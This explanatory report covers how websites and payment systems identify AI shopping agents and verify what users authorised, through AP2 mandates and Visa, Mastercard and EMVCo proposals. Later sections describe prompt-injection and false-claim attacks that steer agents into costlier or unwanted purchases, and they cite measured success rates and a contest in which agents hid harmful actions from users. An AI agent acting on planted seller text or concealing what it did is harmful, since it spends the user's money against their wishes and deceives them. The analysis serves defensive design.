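Cloudflare has led much of this work. Meunier works there, and Major works at Google. On the day Cloudflare added signatures to its verified-bots program, it also began testing a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access, which requires knowing who operates each crawler.

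Lee's *The age of agents* defines Cloudflare's signed agents as agents that individual users generally direct and that sign their requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. A valid signature is not enough to put an agent in this category, because operators must also apply through a form. The protocol itself requires no earlier contact between an agent and a site, but Cloudflare has added its own approval step.

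Google has been more cautious. It signs only some of its agent's requests, so a site can't assume that an unsigned request in the agent's name is forged. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and to treat signatures as a supplement. Amazon's agent service signs its browser traffic with one key for all customers, so a site can't use the signature to tell one customer's agents from another's. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. Visa and Mastercard have also built systems for agents' purchases on these signatures.

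Lee and Rijo name companies that sign, but neither gives the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated, but that total includes both signed and unsigned bots, so a shop cannot use it to estimate how many legitimate orders it would lose by requiring signatures. Rijo's list of signers includes OpenAI's ChatGPT agent but not Muse or Grok, which together with ChatGPT placed most of the orders on Forter's network in late November. However, the list dates from September, the month Meta launched Muse.

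### Recognizing agents by their behavior

Sites can also try to identify agents that do not identify themselves. One method, fingerprinting, combines details such as screen size, fonts and typing rhythm into a pattern typical of one program. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested fingerprinting on seven agents: ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website where each agent made a thousand visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They also recruited 56 students to do the same tasks on their own computers.

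The researchers then trained software to tell which agent made each visit, or whether a person did. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly attributed visits and has a maximum of 1.

| Information the software used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Details of the browser and computer | 0.822 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movements | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 |

Browser details were less useful because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical on the same Mac, but the agents could be recognized by their behavior. Manus averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes, far less than a person. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported running on a Mac. In another test, the researchers' software detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

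The perfect score rests on few human visits. The researchers recorded 546 and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which would be about 109 human visits. If a test finds no errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly

```
3 / n  =  3 / 109  ≈  2.8%   (at 95% confidence)
```

At that rate, a shop with 10,000 human visitors a day would mistake 280 of them for agents. Real customers probably vary more than students at one university. For example, someone whose password manager fills in forms instantly might look like an agent.

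In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also examined how programs set up connections and time their requests. Their software distinguished six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. But it needed time to observe them, and after three requests its F1 score was only a little over 0.6. A signature arrives with the first request, so a site that has to decide immediately can use it.

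Fingerprints also identify a program, not its operator. Browser Use and Skyvern are open source, so a fraudster's copy may behave just like an honest company's, and a site could not then give the two separate reputations. Developers can also change how their agents behave. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude did so, although still far too fast for a person. The researchers accept that future agents may behave more like people.

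Fingerprinting also intrudes on human visitors' privacy, since a site must record how they type and scroll to compare them with agents. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are developing PACT, a protocol to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users.

### Checking how verified bots behave

A site can attach a record of past conduct to a signer's address, but Web Bot Auth has no way for sites to share those records. A small shop may get only a few visits a year from a particular agent. Cloudflare can observe the same agent across many of its customers' sites, so it has much more evidence for judging the agent.

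Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) describes a system for monitoring bots after Cloudflare has verified them. The system tests whether each bot obeys robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid, and whether it slows down when a site returns the error "Too Many Requests". Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that Cloudflare will turn the results into a "trust band", a range that reflects how consistently a bot has respected site owners' wishes. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how low a bot's band can fall before they treat the bot differently. It has not set a date for that.

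Until now, Cloudflare's main sanction has been to remove a bot from its list. It removed Perplexity's bot in 2025 after concluding that the bot had tried to get around sites' blocks. With trust bands, customers could respond to smaller lapses. But both tests suit crawlers better than shopping agents, because an agent could obey robots.txt, slow down on request and still pay with a stolen card.

A site may refuse even a bot with a good record. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that a bot's category now determines whether it gets access. A site can therefore accept a company's search crawler and refuse its training crawler, even if it is equally sure of both crawlers' identities.

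### Telling the users of a shared agent apart

When one operator serves many people, its reputation doesn't separate the honest users from the dishonest ones. Suppose Errandly has 50,000 users who shop at Fern & Pine, and 20 of them are testing stolen cards. If the shop blocks Errandly, it also loses 49,980 honest customers. Cloudflare acknowledges that its usual response to an attack, blocking further requests from the same source, could shut out everyone on an agent platform. Mail receivers had the same problem with the forgeries relayed through Microsoft and Proofpoint.

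Cloudflare's partial solution is a hashed user ID, which it first introduced to detect fraud in customer accounts. It creates the IDs by hashing usernames separately for each domain, so a customer who logs in as "rosa" might be 7f3a at Fern & Pine and c91e at another shop. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, sites can use the ID in their security rules. Fern & Pine could then block 7f3a without blocking Errandly's other users, but the two shops could not match their records by comparing IDs. The method needs a username, so it can't distinguish between customers who check out as guests. A blocked fraudster can also open another account.

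In November 2026, Cloudflare presented the IDs as a way to deal with shared agents and made a broader case for identifying the people behind them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) concerns agents that run on remote servers and hide the user from the website. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains the reasoning. Services such as VPNs also stand between users and sites, but a site could block them and ask users to turn them off. Once most visits come through agents, blocking them is no longer practical, so sites have to decide whether to trust an agent without seeing its user. Cloudflare concludes that users and sites should have the same relationship and security responsibilities as they would without the agent, and that sites need new tools to make this possible.

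The argument depends on agents becoming too common to block, but Cloudflare doesn't give their current share of traffic or say when they might become the majority. Still, a shop might find it too costly to block a popular agent well before agents account for most visits. Cloudflare also sells the kinds of controls it recommends. It has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies, but has not named the members.

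Better identification of agents could also expose their users. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after several groups discussed agents' identity at an IETF meeting in San Francisco. Meunier and Major warn against tying a signing key to an individual, because sites could use it to track that person. Cloudflare's own principle seems to support some restraint, since people who visit a shop directly can often browse without giving a name. The company has also proposed anonymous credentials, which let users prove that they meet a condition without revealing who they are.

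Web Bot Auth is harder to apply to agents that run on a user's own computer. They connect from the user's home network, often through an ordinary browser, so a site may have no obvious sign that an agent is involved. If the operator stored its private key on every user's computer so that the agent could sign requests, any user might be able to copy the key.

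## Signed mandates for purchases by AI agents

A Web Bot Auth signature does not show what the user allowed an agent to buy. When people shop for themselves, the shop and the bank treat their click on "buy" as approval. When an agent clicks, neither can tell whether the user wanted the order. If the user later disputes the charge, the bank might take the money back from a shop that has already shipped the goods. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* explains that a working card may show the bank that an agent can pay, but not that the agent should make this particular purchase.

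Google, Visa, Mastercard and the card-standards body EMVCo have each proposed part of a solution. Only Google's proposal tracks an order from the user's request to the final receipt.

### Open and closed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Development of the standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that also sets standards for logging in without passwords. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has two kinds of mandate:

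- A checkout mandate covers the goods. The agent sends it to the shop.
- A payment mandate covers the money. The agent sends it to the companies that handle the payment.

Either kind can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorizes one final order, while an open mandate sets conditions that a later order must meet.

If the user is present at checkout, the shop first signs a description of the order, including the items and the total price. The agent then drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, so nobody can reuse either mandate for a different order. The user sees the order on a screen and approves it with a fingerprint or a similar check. The software that displayed the order then signs both mandates.

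A user who is away at checkout can't approve the final order. Instead, she approves open mandates in advance, which set conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds an order that meets those conditions, it signs the closed mandates. The companies that receive the closed mandates must then check them against the conditions. Each open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

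AP2's core specification document, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary software, not an AI model, to run the approval screen and carry out every check. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in an outsider's text. They therefore treat every AI model in the process, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker.

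### A worked example: shoes under $120

Suppose Rosa wants a pair of trail shoes that costs $140 at a shop called Tarn. On Monday she tells Errandly's agent to buy them in blue or gray if the total drops below $120 within a week. The agent turns her request into two open mandates, shown here in simplified form:

```
Open checkout mandate
  items:      1 of {TRAIL-W8-BLUE, TRAIL-W8-GRAY}
  merchants:  Tarn
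  agent key:  (public key of Errandly's agent)
  expires:    next Monday

Open payment mandate
  amount:     at most 11999 US cents
  payees:     Tarn
  card:       ending in 4242
  belongs to: (hash of the open checkout mandate)
  agent key:  (same key)
  expires:    next Monday
```

The purchase then takes seven steps:

1. Rosa's phone shows her the conditions. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs both open mandates.
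2. At 3 AM on Thursday, the agent finds that the price has dropped to $109 and puts a blue pair in the cart. Tarn signs a description of the order, which comes to $115 with shipping.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order.
4. The agent sends both payment mandates, open and closed, to the company that runs Rosa's digital wallet. The company checks the amount, the payee and the card, and returns a payment token, which stands in for the card number and is limited to this purchase.
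5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to Tarn. Tarn checks the product and quantity, then asks its payment processor to charge the card.
6. The processor checks the payment mandates and confirms that they belong to this order.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and Tarn signs one for the order.

The purchase involves seven signatures: two from Rosa's phone, two from the agent, two from Tarn and one from the processor. If Rosa disputes the charge, the hash of the order links the records held by the shop and the payment companies, though AP2 does not specify who bears the loss.

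AP2's standard condition for goods is a list of product codes, so the agent must translate Rosa's words into Tarn's codes, even when she makes a request that has no code, such as "comfortable shoes for a muddy race". If Tarn can't tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings Rosa back to approve the order herself.

The limit is 11999 because AP2 defines this amount in cents and allows purchases at exactly the maximum. But an example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. Two programs that followed different parts of the documentation could disagree about Rosa's limit by a factor of a hundred. Similar disagreements between email programs about how to read the sender field have let forgeries through.

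### Which changes the checks catch

Tarn receives Rosa's conditions for the goods, and the wallet company receives her conditions for the payment. Each can catch errors that the other would miss:

| Order the agent tries to place | Shop's check | Wallet company's check |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pair, $115 | passes | passes |
| Blue pair, $125 | passes | fails |
| Red pair, $115 | fails | passes |
| Blue pair and socks, $119 | fails | passes |
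| Blue pair from another shop, $115 | fails | fails |
| Second blue pair the next day, $115 | may pass | may pass |

The socks fail because the items must match exactly. Let r be the number of items the mandate requires, c the number in the order, and m the largest number of items in the order that can be paired with a requirement, using each item and requirement once. The condition holds only if

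```
m = r = c
```

For the blue pair alone, all three numbers are 1. With the socks, c is 2 while m and r are still 1, so Tarn must refuse the order even though it costs less than $120.

The separation also gives Rosa some privacy. The wallet company doesn't need to know what she is buying, and a shop that knew her limit might raise its price to $119.99. But the payment token passes through the shop and may contain the payment mandates, so Tarn might be able to read the limit unless the token is encrypted.

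The second pair is harder to stop, because each order meets the conditions when a company checks it separately from the other. AP2 makes the agent responsible for not using a mandate twice, and suggests that the operator have ordinary software check each closed mandate before signing it. The wallet company, card network or processor may also refuse a second order, but AP2 does not require them to.

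### Who signs for the user

Rosa's phone can sign for her only if she has a digital credential that is tied to a key on the phone and comes from an organization the shop and the payment companies trust. Many users have no such credential, so AP2 also lets the agent's operator sign. In that case, Rosa would approve the conditions in Errandly's app, and Errandly's server would sign the open mandates with its own key.

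This is simpler for Rosa, but every shop and payment company has to decide whether to trust Errandly and each of the other operators. A small operator might struggle to get enough of them to trust it. The signature would also prove only that Errandly vouches for Rosa's approval, not that Rosa gave it. Fern & Pine's mailing service can likewise sign any invoice in the shop's name.

AP2 requires operators to keep this key out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could write its own conditions and sign them as the user's. An intruder who could use the key might forge conditions for all of Errandly's customers, whereas a key stolen from Rosa's phone would endanger only Rosa.

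### Visa's register of agents

AP2 limits what an agent can do without requiring anyone to trust the agent. It leaves shops to identify agents by other means, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how Visa developed that protocol with Cloudflare on top of Web Bot Auth.

Under Visa's protocol, an operator must register its agent, and Visa publishes the agent's public key in a directory it hosts. Each signature includes a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. It must also include a single-use nonce, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional, so that Cloudflare can reject copied requests. Shops that already use Cloudflare can have it run all the checks without changing their own systems.

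If Errandly had registered, its agent would use the browsing tag while watching Tarn's price and the paying tag when placing the order. Tarn would learn that the agent was registered with Visa, but the signature wouldn't include any of Rosa's conditions.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) describes the signature as a way for a merchant to verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act." But the agent signs with its own key, not the user's, so the signature alone shows that an operator approved by Visa vouches for the user's permission. The agent can also send details such as an email address or loyalty number, which help the merchant recognize a returning customer but don't show what that customer asked for.

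*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants, similarly argues that registration with a card network does not by itself give a shop portable and legally recognized proof of whom an agent represents and what that person authorized. Birch adds that if the business behind an agent is a shell company, a valid signature does not identify any real party. Malware authors have used shell companies to pass the identity checks for Windows certificates, so the reliability of Visa's register will depend heavily on how well Visa screens applicants.

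Mastercard has a similar register for its Agent Pay service. According to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. Agents are therefore untrusted by default, but only within that payment system. An agent that types a card number into a shop's ordinary checkout page may not need to use it.

### Mastercard's record of what the user approved

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent on March 5, 2026, in collaboration with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. It is compatible with AP2 and has a similar structure. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, divides the record into layers. For Rosa's shoes there would be three:

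| Layer | Signer | Content | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that provides Rosa's card credential | Her identity, the card's last four digits and her phone's public key | about a year |
| 2 | Rosa's phone | Her conditions and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final order for Tarn, and the final payment for the card network | about 5 minutes |

The first layer contains the public key for checking the second, and the second contains the key for checking the third. By checking the layers in sequence, Tarn or the card network can trace the agent's order back to Rosa's approval. If Rosa had been present to approve the final order, the record would need only the first two layers, and her approval would expire after about 15 minutes.

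Unlike AP2, which lets the operator sign for the user, Mastercard's design always has the user's device sign the second layer. A shop therefore doesn't have to rely on Errandly's claim that Rosa approved. But Rosa must first have the credential in layer 1, and the specification leaves others to decide how she gets it.

Software can enforce only some of the user's conditions. Under Mastercard's draft, verifiers check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but product name, brand, color and size are only background information. If Rosa's mandate gave the size only as a description, an agent that bought size 9 instead of size 8 could still pass every automatic check. The record might help her prove the mistake afterward. Fourez adds that shops can use the record to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation before completing an order.

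### EMVCo's draft for limits that last

Signed mandates work best for a single purchase. PYMNTS gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Suppose the agent spends $70, $85 and $90 at three different shops, for a total of $245. A fourth order for $60 would bring the total to $305, but no shop could detect this from its own records.

AP2 has a budget condition for such cases, and whoever checks it must keep a running total. That works if all the payments go through one wallet company. If the agent uses two cards from different companies, each company may know only part of the total.

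EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services" on September 1, 2026 (EMVCo, 2026). This shared system would let payment companies register, look up and update a user's permission before, during and after each purchase. EMVCo presents it as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. The signature would show what the user approved, and the shared record would show how much of that permission remained.

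EMVCo accepted comments on the draft until September 30, and no company has to adopt Intent Services. Clinton Allen, who chairs the task force, warns in an article for EMVCo that the many existing and emerging protocols could fragment the market. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), payments consultant Eric Grover says that reaching consensus among competing card networks is "notoriously slow and highly political."

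### What each proposal proves

| Proposal | What it proves | To whom | Who holds the private keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | The user set these conditions, or approved this exact order | The shop and the payment companies | The user's device or the agent's operator, plus the agent, the shop and the processor |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | A Visa-registered agent is browsing or paying | The shop, or a company that filters its traffic | The agent's operator |
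| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard) | The agent's order traces back to the cardholder's approval | The shop and the card network | The credential provider, the user's device and the agent |
| Intent Services (EMVCo draft) | A permission is still active and has not run out | Authorized payment companies and shops | Not specified in EMVCo's announcement |

A shop could combine several of these systems. Tarn might use Visa's protocol to decide whether to let Errandly's agent into its website, and a mandate to decide whether to accept the order. But it would have to support each system separately, and a small shop may not find that worthwhile while few agents carry mandates. Under AP2, a shop that doesn't support mandates can return an error to indicate this, and the agent can then use an ordinary checkout, so a missing mandate is not in itself a reason to refuse an order.

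### Pilots and early use

Businesses are testing some of these systems on invoices. In October 2026, Visa began a pilot with BILL, whose software helps companies pay their bills, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payments. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AI agents start and complete the payments through suppliers' online portals. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognize the agent. According to *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (FinWave Japan, 2026), the agent pays with tokens and no longer needs a shared login.

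Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) describes the payments as needing no human authentication. But the buyer has already approved each invoice, so the agent has much less freedom than one that chooses which shoes to buy.

The other main pilot gives the agent more discretion. Daly reports in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) that Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, has completed the first phase of a test with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades when the account needed money. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. A second AI agent, run by Kinexys, could then make the trade, pass the request to a person or refuse it. The test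 involved one agent on each side, so it does not show how mandates would work among thousands of shops and operators that have no contract with each other.

Several announcements describe only one or a few transactions. Visa and Lianlian (2026) reported that an agent bought a product sample from a supplier, and Visa (2026) reported test payments with Bank of China (Hong Kong). PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails* describes a payment with the Spanish bank BBVA in which Visa used a biometric check to meet the European Union's rules on customer authentication.

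Wider deployment has begun in Europe. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions there in July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard has enabled all its European issuers for Agent Pay. Birch used AI to check the talk and warns that errors may remain. Even if the figures are right, they count the companies that can take part, not the purchases agents have made.

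Daly gives no transaction count for either pilot, and the available sales figures don't separate orders with mandates from those without. Birch cites Meta's figure of more than $200 for the average purchase by its Muse agent. If other agents' orders were about as large, the $20 million that Stripe recorded from Black Friday to Cyber Monday would be roughly 100,000 agent orders. Many of them probably had no mandate, since most agent orders on Forter's network went through ordinary store pages.

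### Honest agents that look like fraud

A payment can fail even with a valid mandate. Banks and shops use systems that block automated fraud, and an honest agent can look much like the programs those systems are meant to catch. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gave Daly the example of a 3 AM purchase from a cloud server with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. Rosa's shoe order fits that description. Visa's *From bot to buyer* also warns that agents' transactions often match patterns that older fraud systems block. Both companies sell payment services and neither gives a rate of mistaken refusals, but the problem follows directly from how such systems work.

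Suppose a bank declines every nighttime payment from a cloud server. Before agents became common, it received 1,000 such payments a month, of which 900 were fraudulent. Agents then add 2,000 legitimate ones.

| | Fraud stopped | Honest payments declined | Fraud as a share of all declined payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After agents | 900 | 2,100 | 30% |

The rule stops as much fraud as before, but most of the payments it declines are now legitimate. The bank could exempt payments that come with a valid mandate. If 1,800 of the 2,000 agent payments had one, the bank would decline 300 legitimate payments instead of 2,100.

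To do this, the bank has to know that an agent was involved and receive evidence of the mandate. AP2 lets payment messages indicate that an agent took part, and EMVCo may later develop a standard indicator. Brodsky wants companies to build checks on agents into payment and fraud systems, and expects that until companies do so, agents' payments will stay limited to those a human has approved in advance. An exemption would also give fraudsters a reason to register their own agents or trick users into approving mandates, much as Microsoft's SmartScreen gave malware writers a reason to buy certificates.

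## Correctly signed actions the user did not want

A valid mandate shows that an agent's order met the conditions the user approved, but not that the user wanted that particular purchase. Agents differ most from email in whom a fraudster has to deceive. A mail server signs the messages its users send, and nothing written in a message changes what the server does next, so a fraudster who sends authenticated phishing has to deceive the person who reads it. An AI agent reads other people's text before it decides what to order, so a fraudster can deceive the agent into signing an order the user did not want.

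### A worse pair of shoes

Suppose Rosa, from the earlier example, asks for "good trail shoes for under $120" instead of a particular pair. Errandly's agent lists ten models in her size at Tarn, and she approves the list and the price limit with her fingerprint. The agent narrows the choice to a sturdy pair for $94 and a flimsy pair for $117, both including shipping. Tarn lets outside sellers write their own product descriptions, and the flimsy pair's seller falsely says in its description that the sturdy pair is no longer available and that its own shoe has replaced it. The agent relies on this claim and orders the flimsy pair.

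Every signature is valid, from Rosa's phone to the payment processor. The shoe is on her list, the order contains one item, and the total is below her limit. She has paid $23 more for a worse product, and every check has passed because none of them compares the shoe the agent chose with the one it passed over.

AP2's designers expect some prompt injection to succeed and rely on the signed conditions to limit the damage. If L is the user's limit and p is the price of the product the agent would otherwise have bought, the overspending is at most

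```
L − p  =  $119.99 − $94  =  $25.99
```

If the shoes are worthless, Rosa loses the whole $117. Her limit also does not cap the seller's gain. A page that steers 10,000 shoppers' agents this way costs the shoppers $230,000 in total.

### How often sellers' text changed the choice

For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In ten further trials, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. The AP2 mandates remained valid in all of these trials.

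Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. Debi and colleagues also measured the ranking, not completed purchases, which a user would still have had to approve.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on one of AP2's sample shopping agents. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant that could write any text in its listings, choose the order of its products and decide what went into the carts it signed.

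| Effect of the merchant's text | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The signed order has an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The agent recommends the costlier of two suitable products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates come from wording the researchers had improved over three rounds. In the first round they were 32% and 14%.

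The third attack, which cost Rosa $23, contains no instruction, only a false statement about the products. This makes it harder for a model to resist. Recent Claude Opus models obeyed instructions to promote a product in no more than 4.4% of scenarios, so developers can evidently train models to ignore instructions on a web page. But false statements worked in 71.8% of trials across 27 models from six organizations. A shopping agent can't ignore everything a product page states, because it needs the page for sizes, prices and stock.

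A false statement led Claude Opus 5 to choose the more expensive product in 1.2% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 41.1%. Rates for 17 Google models ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, with the lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the highest for its successor, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Claude Opus 5 sometimes asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was in stock. A shop or bank cannot tell from a mandate's signature which model made the choice.

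Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same claim on a web page it had fetched, it recommended the costlier product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials without the claim. There were too few trials to give a precise rate, but the results suggest that the assistant's defenses worked better on text from the user than on text from the web.

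Tests that use fixed text can make agents look much safer than they are. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with text that an attacking program revised after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Fixed text | Revised text | Revised text, to change the agent's answer | Revised text, to change something on the site |
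|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

A patient seller can revise a product page too, but would have to infer from sales whether the attack had succeeded, while the attacking program learned this at once. The text can also come from someone other than the seller. In one test in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a planted customer review recommends a rival product, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent buys that exact product.

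### Four causes of an unwanted order

A signed order can be wrong because an outsider's text influenced the agent, the user's conditions were vague, a thief used the operator's key, or the agent departed from its instructions on its own.

| Cause | What signatures do before the purchase | What they show in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text or false claims | Signed conditions limit the order | What the agent ordered, but not what it had read |
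| A vague mandate | Nothing, if the order fits the vague terms | That the user accepted those terms, which helps the shop |
| A stolen operator key | Limit the thief only if the user's own device signs the conditions | Whose key signed, but not who used it |
| An agent that departs from its instructions | Signed conditions limit the order | Whether the order broke the conditions |

A vague mandate can harm the user even if everyone is honest. Software can check that a shoe is on Rosa's list, but not that it is "good". If she dislikes the pair that arrives, Tarn can show that she agreed to any of ten models.

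A thief with the operator's key doesn't need an AI model, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. If Rosa's phone signed her conditions, a thief with the agent's key would also need a copy of her mandate and could buy only what it allows. If Errandly signs the conditions, a thief with that key can forge them.

There is less evidence on how often agents go wrong unprompted. Four of Louck and colleagues' experiments included trials without the false claim, and the agent avoided the costlier product in all 84 of those trials. The true error rate could still be about 3.6% (3 ÷ 84), and the agents only had to choose between two products. A task with many steps gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Signed conditions have an advantage here because the software that checks them refuses any order over the limit,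 whatever the reason.

### Narrower mandates and spending limits

Louck and colleagues took successful attacks on 27 models and checked how many of them AP2's existing conditions would have stopped.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Successful attacks | Stopped by AP2's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker | 634 | all, by a list of approved payees |
| The price rises above the one displayed | 534 | all, by a limit at the requested price |
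| An extra item appears but the total stays the same | 597 | none, by a limit on the amount |
| The agent picks a costlier product | 567 | all, by a tight limit, but not by a generous one |

AP2's rule that items must match exactly should catch many of the extra items, as it caught the socks in the earlier example. But conditions help only if someone fills them in, and the AP2 sample agent for users who are present at checkout left them empty.

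A $100 limit would have prevented the purchase of the flimsy shoes, and so would a mandate for one exact model. But Rosa didn't know that a good pair cost $94 until the agent had searched, and that limit would also have excluded a better pair at $110. To write a narrow enough mandate, she would have to do much of the shopping herself. The agent could search first and then ask her to sign for a single product, but the seller's false claim could influence that search too.

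Spending limits are more useful against large or repeated losses. If Rosa's mandate allows $300 a month and someone keeps a running total across all her cards, neither a thief nor a faulty agent can spend more than that under the mandate.

### Asking the user again

Louck and colleagues propose a rule for cases that the other checks miss. The agent must ask the user to confirm a purchase if the user has set no budget and the product costs more than the cheapest suitable one. The rule flagged all 68 orders that false claims had corrupted. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests in which a costlier product was the right choice and the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget.

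The paper concludes that stating a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. That seems true only if the budget is too low to cover the promoted product. Rosa had set a limit of $120, which under the rule would permit spending $117, so she would not have been asked anything. The rule also fails to catch a worse product at the same price.

A second approval works only if the user can see what is wrong. Rosa has no reason to reject a $117 pair of shoes unless the approval screen also shows the $94 pair. If she asks the agent why it chose the $117 pair, it may repeat the seller's claim. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, all four models in the table were easier to manipulate into giving a false answer than into changing something on a site. Attackers can also try to hide what the agent has done. In the public contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect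 Prompt Injections?* (2026), judges checked whether the agent carried out the harmful action and whether its reply concealed it.

Users who get frequent requests may also learn to approve them without reading. If the agent asked only about expensive items or unfamiliar shops, it would send fewer requests but let through many small losses like Rosa's. Every request also makes the agent less useful, since Rosa wanted it to buy the shoes at 3 AM while she slept.

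### What a signed log can settle

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that without a mandate, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. AP2's linked records show both. If Rosa's limit was $119.99 and the agent spent $160, the records show that the order broke her conditions and that a company should have refused it but didn't.

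They do not explain why the agent preferred the flimsy shoes. Louck and colleagues' structural checks rejected none of the 68 orders corrupted by false claims, because each listed a real product at its displayed price. An investigator with the same records would find nothing wrong either. To show what the page said, Errandly would have to keep a copy of what its agent read, and the seller could dispute the copy. If the seller had signed the product description along with the order, Rosa could prove that the false claim came from the seller.

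### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit-card use at $50. Under card-network rules, the shop usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase, but the bank often does if it confirmed the cardholder's identity at checkout. These protections depend on whether the purchase was unauthorized, which for credit cards means that the person who used the card had no actual or apparent authority to do so and the cardholder received no benefit.

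If a thief used Errandly's stolen key to forge Rosa's conditions, she would have a strong case. In the shoe example her case is weak, because she authorized the agent, the order met her conditions and she received the shoes. She could accuse the seller of deception, but she would first have to discover the false claim, and few people would pursue a seller for $23. She can't easily argue that no contract exists, since nearly every US state has adopted a law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

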